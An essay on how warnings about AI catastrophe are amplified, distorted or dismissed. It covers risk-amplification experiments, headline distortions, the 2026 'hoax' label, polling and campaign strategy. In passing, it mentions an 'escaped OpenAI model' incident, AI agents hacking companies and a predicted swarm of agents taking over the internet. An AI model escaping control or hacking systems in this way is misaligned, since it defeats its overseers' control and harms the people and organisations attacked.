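Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, asked why hazards that experts consider minor sometimes cause great public alarm. They compared society to a stereo receiver. News of a danger passes through "stations," such as scientists, regulators, journalists, campaigners and friends, who each strengthen some parts of the message and weaken others. For example, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant was unlikely to kill anyone, but it led to stricter rules and greater opposition to nuclear power. Stations can also play a danger down. In the 1980s, the public took relatively little interest in the well-documented hazards of smoking, radon gas in homes and driving without a seat belt.

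Kasperson and colleagues suggested that adding or removing a symbol, such as "big business," may be the most powerful way to change how people receive a message. Adding a killer robot to a story about AI could have the same effect.

They also denied that there is a "true" risk that society then distorts, because the public's response partly determines how large a risk is. That is a good reason not to treat every alarmed reaction as a mistake. But people don't need to know how dangerous AI is to check whether a headline matches the study it reports.

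Mehdi Moussaïd and colleagues later tested part of this theory in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (2015), using a version of the children's game of telephone. As people passed on information about an antibacterial agent, the content gradually disappeared while the sense of danger grew.

Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, tested the idea again with 154 people, mostly in their early twenties, in 14 chains. The first person in each chain read four articles that gave a balanced account of either nuclear energy or food additives, then wrote a message for the next person. That person read only the message and wrote a new one, and the chain continued this way for eight positions.

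Each time someone retold a message about nuclear energy, a statement had a 37% chance of disappearing and a 43% chance of being distorted. If 37% of statements disappeared at every retelling, only about 4% (0.63⁷) of those in the first message would remain in the eighth. People also added statements of their own, and the messages became more negative as they passed them on.

Jagiello and Hills concluded that negativity grows faster for dreaded risks, meaning those that seem uncontrollable, involuntary and catastrophic. If so, it should grow especially fast in warnings of AI catastrophe. But their evidence is weak. Negativity rose significantly in the nuclear chains and not in the food chains, but a direct test found no significant difference between the trends (P = 0.62). With seven chains on each topic, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

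The researchers also tested whether showing people the original articles would correct the distortion. In each chain, two people took the sixth position. One read the original articles and the latest message, while the other read only the message. Seeing the articles cut the share of distorted statements from 61% to 20%. It didn't significantly reduce negativity, although there were again too few chains to rule out an effect.

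A University of Warwick press release gave a much gloomier account, quoting Hills as saying that the more people share information, "the more resilient it becomes to correction." That may be true of the tone, but the correction removed about two-thirds of the factual distortion. This gives campaigns a practical reason to link every short post to a full, readable source.

Retelling doesn't always increase alarm. *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception* (Popovic, Bentele and colleagues, 2020) found that people who had been through a stressful task became less concerned than others after reading about a risk and describing it to someone else. In *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain ‘Danger’ in network experiments*, players could tell their neighbors in a network that they were safe or in danger, and false reassurances spread faster than true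 warnings. A follow-up, *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger*, found that false reassurances traveled further than warnings in the first round of a game, but less far in later rounds. People may therefore be more inclined to pass on reassurances about disasters they have never experienced, such as an AI catastrophe.

These experiments used messages about other dangers, so their results may not fully apply to AI. A balanced article can become more negative as people retell it, but a warning of extinction is already about as negative as it can be. People retelling it are more likely to drop its qualifications, such as how probable the disaster is, when it might happen and what would prevent it.

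News organizations also choose which dangers to cover. *Media amplification under the floodlight* (Bryce, 2025) analyzed 20 years of risk news in the United States and found that coverage of the "War on Terror" and Covid-19 reduced coverage of other risks. A surge of extinction warnings might similarly reduce coverage of other AI stories.

### From study to headline

UC Merced's announcement of Menon and Zhang's experiment on job forecasts shows how a finding can change within a single page.

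| Where it appears | Wording |
|---|---|
| Abstract of the study | Concern about technological unemployment increased; policy preferences did not change |
| Text of the announcement | "modest increases in concern" |
| Caption | Workers were "slightly more worried" |
| Headline | "People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI" |

The headline reduces a small increase in worry to zero and presents that change as people's overall level of worry. The experiment measured how much a forecast added to people's worry, which could be very little even if they were already very worried. A campaigner who read only the headline would conclude that warnings about jobs don't worry people, but the study found that they do, although they don't win support for policies. "Job Warnings Raise Worry, Not Support for New Policies" would have been accurate and just as short.

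UC Merced's caption also calls the forecasts an "AI-takeover timeline." The texts described AI replacing workers, but "takeover" suggests machines seizing control. Kasperson and colleagues had this kind of added symbol in mind.

Hoes's social media post announcing the extinction headline experiments correctly reported the main result, that extinction warnings do not distract people from other harms. But the post also changed part of the finding. The abstract had already treated participants' beliefs about how likely each harm was as a measure of concern, and Hoes went further by describing this concern as priority, writing that people "consistently prioritize current threats" over "sci-fi doom."

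In both cases the researchers or their university introduced the distortion, before any journalist was involved. The abstract by Trippenbach and colleagues also overstates how consistently existential risk came last. Summaries from researchers and their universities are therefore not always safe to repeat.

Journalists can exaggerate in the other direction. Below its headline, the Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of respondents "warn of moderate risk." The headline omits "moderate," and "warn" overstates what respondents did, which was answer a pollster's question. These examples show how distortion happens, but measuring how common it is would require comparing a large random sample of AI studies with their press coverage.

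### Hype, science fiction, panic and hoax

Opponents have used or could use at least four labels to dismiss warnings about AI, and each makes a different accusation:

- **Hype** implies that AI is much less capable than its makers claim and that talk of danger helps to sell it. Critics argued in 2023 that the image of an all-powerful machine benefits technology firms. A commenter on *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* thinks the political left's view is now closer to "AI is a scam."
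- **Science fiction** implies that the danger belongs in films.
- **Moral panic** implies that the public is overreacting to a minor problem. Trippenbach and colleagues fear that opponents will use this label against campaigns about everyday harms.
- **Hoax** implies that someone invented the danger on purpose.

A campaign needs different answers for different kinds of doubt. Evidence that AI agents can hack companies is a good reply to someone who thinks AI doesn't work, but not to someone who suspects that the companies staged the hack.

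In an essay published on September 12, 2026, Amodei called for slower AI development and worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet, causing hundreds of billions of dollars or more in damage. Two days later, President Trump's version, which he called a "hoax," was that "Robots will be marching into our Cities, and getting rid of us all!" (quoted in RTL Today's *Truth Social posts*, 2026). Other people had warned of extinction that month, so Trump did not invent that part, but marching robots are much easier to ridicule than software agents that break into computers.

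Trump's allies had cast doubt on warnings about AI before he did. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reports that David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, had blamed the alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. The week before Trump's posts, Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the backlash was a coordinated "psyop" linked to the election season. Trump then grouped AI risk with climate change, the Russia investigation and his impeachments. Supporters who already believed those were hoaxes could reject the new warning without examining it.

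The labels applied to AI warnings can contradict each other. People who call the warnings hype think they are good for business, while Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy." Pointing out the contradiction probably won't help a campaign much, because the two accusations appeal to different audiences.

Messages about everyday harms can be distorted too. According to Basu, Trump described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers, and has also called the affordability crisis a hoax. Yet Stan reports that in a poll that week, 47% of Republicans opposed data centers, so many of Trump's own voters shared the concern he was dismissing.

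### Whether the hoax label worked

Most Americans stayed worried after Trump's posts. Four days later, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most people worried AI models would act on their own to harm people. On September 30, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and that 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. In early October, Ortutay and Sanders reported that 64% thought AI was developing too fast.

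These polls rule out a collapse in public concern, but not a smaller effect. They don't show what people would have thought if Trump had said nothing, and concern might then have risen further in a month full of alarming news.

An effect on one party can also be hard to see in national figures. If Republicans are a third of adults and the label reduced their concern by 12 points, the national figure would fall by only 4 points, which is about the margin of error of many polls. The wide gap between the parties in late September is consistent with such an effect, but the gap had started to grow before Trump's posts. To measure the effect, researchers could show people a warning and randomly vary whether they also read Trump's reply.

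The evidence is slightly better on how to answer people who call AI risk science fiction. Participants in Engagious's August dial tests heard a script about the escaped OpenAI model, which included an admission that the danger sounds like Hollywood. They then brought up *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Trippenbach and colleagues worry that such films make the danger seem unreal, but here they seem to have helped people understand the incident. The tests had no control group, so this is only suggestive.

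Engagious also tested an optimistic script for the other side. Many participants did not believe its promises about health, food and the economy, or its claim that AI would solve its own energy problem. This suggests that such promises are a weak reply to a safety campaign. Calling the campaign a hoax could work better, because it attacks the speaker's motives without promising anything.

### From everyday anger to general safety rules

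Distortion can also change what a campaign seems to be asking for. In March, protesters gathered outside Anthropic's office to oppose the race to build more powerful AI. Transformer reported that some AI-generated coverage illustrated the protest with a picture of a crowd in front of a "SAVE OUR JOBS" banner. Anyone who saw only the picture would have thought the protesters wanted to protect jobs.

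Trippenbach and colleagues hope to benefit from a similar shift. They argue that people worry about AI as part of many other problems, and that these worries can combine into pressure for a general policy. They compare this to how concerns about air quality, biodiversity and energy security came together as "the environment," but call the comparison a guide, not a prediction.

Their main example is suicide after conversations with chatbots. Anger over these deaths could lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits, legal liability, and rules on transparency and whistleblowers. Once the rules and regulators exist, governments could use them against catastrophic risk too.

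How well this would work depends on the details of each rule. The table's last column roughly shows what would be missing.

| Rule | What a law on chatbot suicides might require | What catastrophic risk would also require |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Tests of how a chatbot responds to distressed teenagers | Tests for hacking, deception and help with weapons, including before a company uses a system internally |
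| Audits | Checks on protections for young users | Access to the most capable unreleased systems |
| Liability | Compensation for families | A way to deter disasters too large for any company to pay for |
| Transparency and whistleblowers | Reports of harm to users | Little more, if the law covers all serious dangers |

Liability is the hardest to extend. A company worth $100 billion can lose only $100 billion in court, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no more reason to prevent a $1 trillion disaster than a $100 billion one. Whistleblower protection is the easiest, since the same law could protect an employee who reports either kind of danger.

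Trippenbach and colleagues accept that the plan could fail if politicians pass only age restrictions, parental controls, content warnings or symbolic bans. These would calm the public without giving regulators any new ability to inspect AI systems, and the campaign would have used up public anger on rules that do nothing about catastrophe. To prevent this, they want campaigners to present each harm as evidence that AI needs general rules, and to keep pushing after the first success.

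Researchers could start to check the theory now by counting how many of the 16 chatbot laws American states passed in 2026 require testing or audits that go beyond protecting children. If hardly any do, that would be early evidence that the plan is stalling.

### Leicht's case against a movement

Anton Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* argues that even a successful popular movement would probably demand the wrong things, because the rules needed to make AI safe keep changing with the technology. A movement formed to stop AI at GPT-4's level of capability would now have an unworkable demand. Its leaders could not easily replace that demand, because members judge a movement by whether it sticks to its demands and may see a change as betrayal.

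Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone can see whether deaths are falling. AI safety has no such measure, so nobody would notice if the risk of extinction fell by half.

Leicht also expects other causes to take over the movement. To attract enough people, it would have to appeal to anger about jobs, the environment and big technology companies, which are easier to campaign on than loss of control. Politicians could then satisfy public demand for "AI regulation" with rules that do little for safety.

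Trippenbach and colleagues say they agree with Leicht that nobody should build a movement narrowly focused on AI safety. But they conclude that the movement should be broader, while Leicht thinks breadth would let other causes capture it.

Leicht's other main objection is about credibility. The Senate rejected a ban on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1, partly, Leicht argues, because senators believed the opposition was genuine. If wealthy donors had organized that opposition, supporters of the ban could have dismissed it as "astroturf," or fake grassroots support. Leicht fears that people who had wanted regulation all along would then come under suspicion too.

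Sacks's talk of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" closely resembles the attack that Leicht predicted. But it followed warnings from AI executives and a real hacking incident, so avoiding movement-building would probably not have prevented it. Polls later that month showed strong public support for safety standards, but they don't settle whether Leicht is right either, because Leicht is mainly worried about what politicians believe. Politicians could read those polls and decide that donors had manufactured the concern.

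Leicht recommends separate groups for particular constituencies, such as workers, artists and young people, instead of a mass movement. The model is Encode, a youth advocacy group that has worked on laws against sexual abuse images of children. Such groups are harder to capture or dismiss because their members have a real stake in the issue. They would lose much of that advantage if donors concerned mainly with extinction secretly funded them.

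Transformer argues the opposite, that AI safety groups may be unable to win without support from many more kinds of people. Leicht's objections are strongest against a single organization that tries to speak for everyone, and weaker against a temporary alliance for one law, because its members can separate after the vote.

### Leading with a lesser fear

Some people who fear extinction don't want to talk about anything else. In the discussion of *AI Safety Policy Won't Go On Like This*, one commenter complained that "strategies on how not to be killed" make an unattractive political message. Another replied that survival is "still the thing I care about." *The current AI strategic landscape* argues for a movement that engages everyone, but says people should work on what they believe in "and do so honestly."

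Campaigners can honestly choose which reason to give first. Everyone who argues for a policy leaves something out, and a campaigner can sincerely care about both extinction and children. Campaigners deceive people when they give a reason they don't believe, deny their main reason, or use one danger to win support for a rule that does nothing about that danger. A group that feared loss of control would also mislead people by reassuring them with FrameWorks' statement that AI is not conscious.

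Campaigners can judge a message by asking whether supporters would feel cheated if they learned the campaign's full reasons. Parents who want chatbots tested would probably not mind that the campaigner also worries about losing control of AI. But workers who joined to protect their jobs might mind a great deal if the campaign gave up help for the unemployed in exchange for tests of advanced models. The main danger to trust may come when the campaign has to decide what to trade away.

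The Engagious script does fairly well by this standard. It begins with jobs, data centers and children, but the audience hears about catastrophic risk before the policies. A campaign that opened with only jobs and left its main concern for later would be harder to defend.

A campaign that leads with jobs and hides its other concerns would also be likely to get caught, since Trippenbach and colleagues have published the strategy and their reasons for it. Suppose hiding those concerns wins 4 points more support than being open, but getting caught loses 10 points. Hiding them is then worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught is below 40%. The real loss could be much smaller, because many people care more about a rule than about who proposed it. It could be larger among conservatives who have already heard that the whole issue is a hoax.

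A campaign may lose very little support by being open about its fear of catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that reading about extinction makes people take present-day harms less seriously, so mentioning catastrophe second probably won't undo a message about jobs or children. Most Americans are now at least somewhat concerned about human survival. A campaign could say, "Test chatbots because they are hurting children now, and because we fear that people could lose control of AI." It should run an experiment to see whether the second reason loses any support before cutting it.
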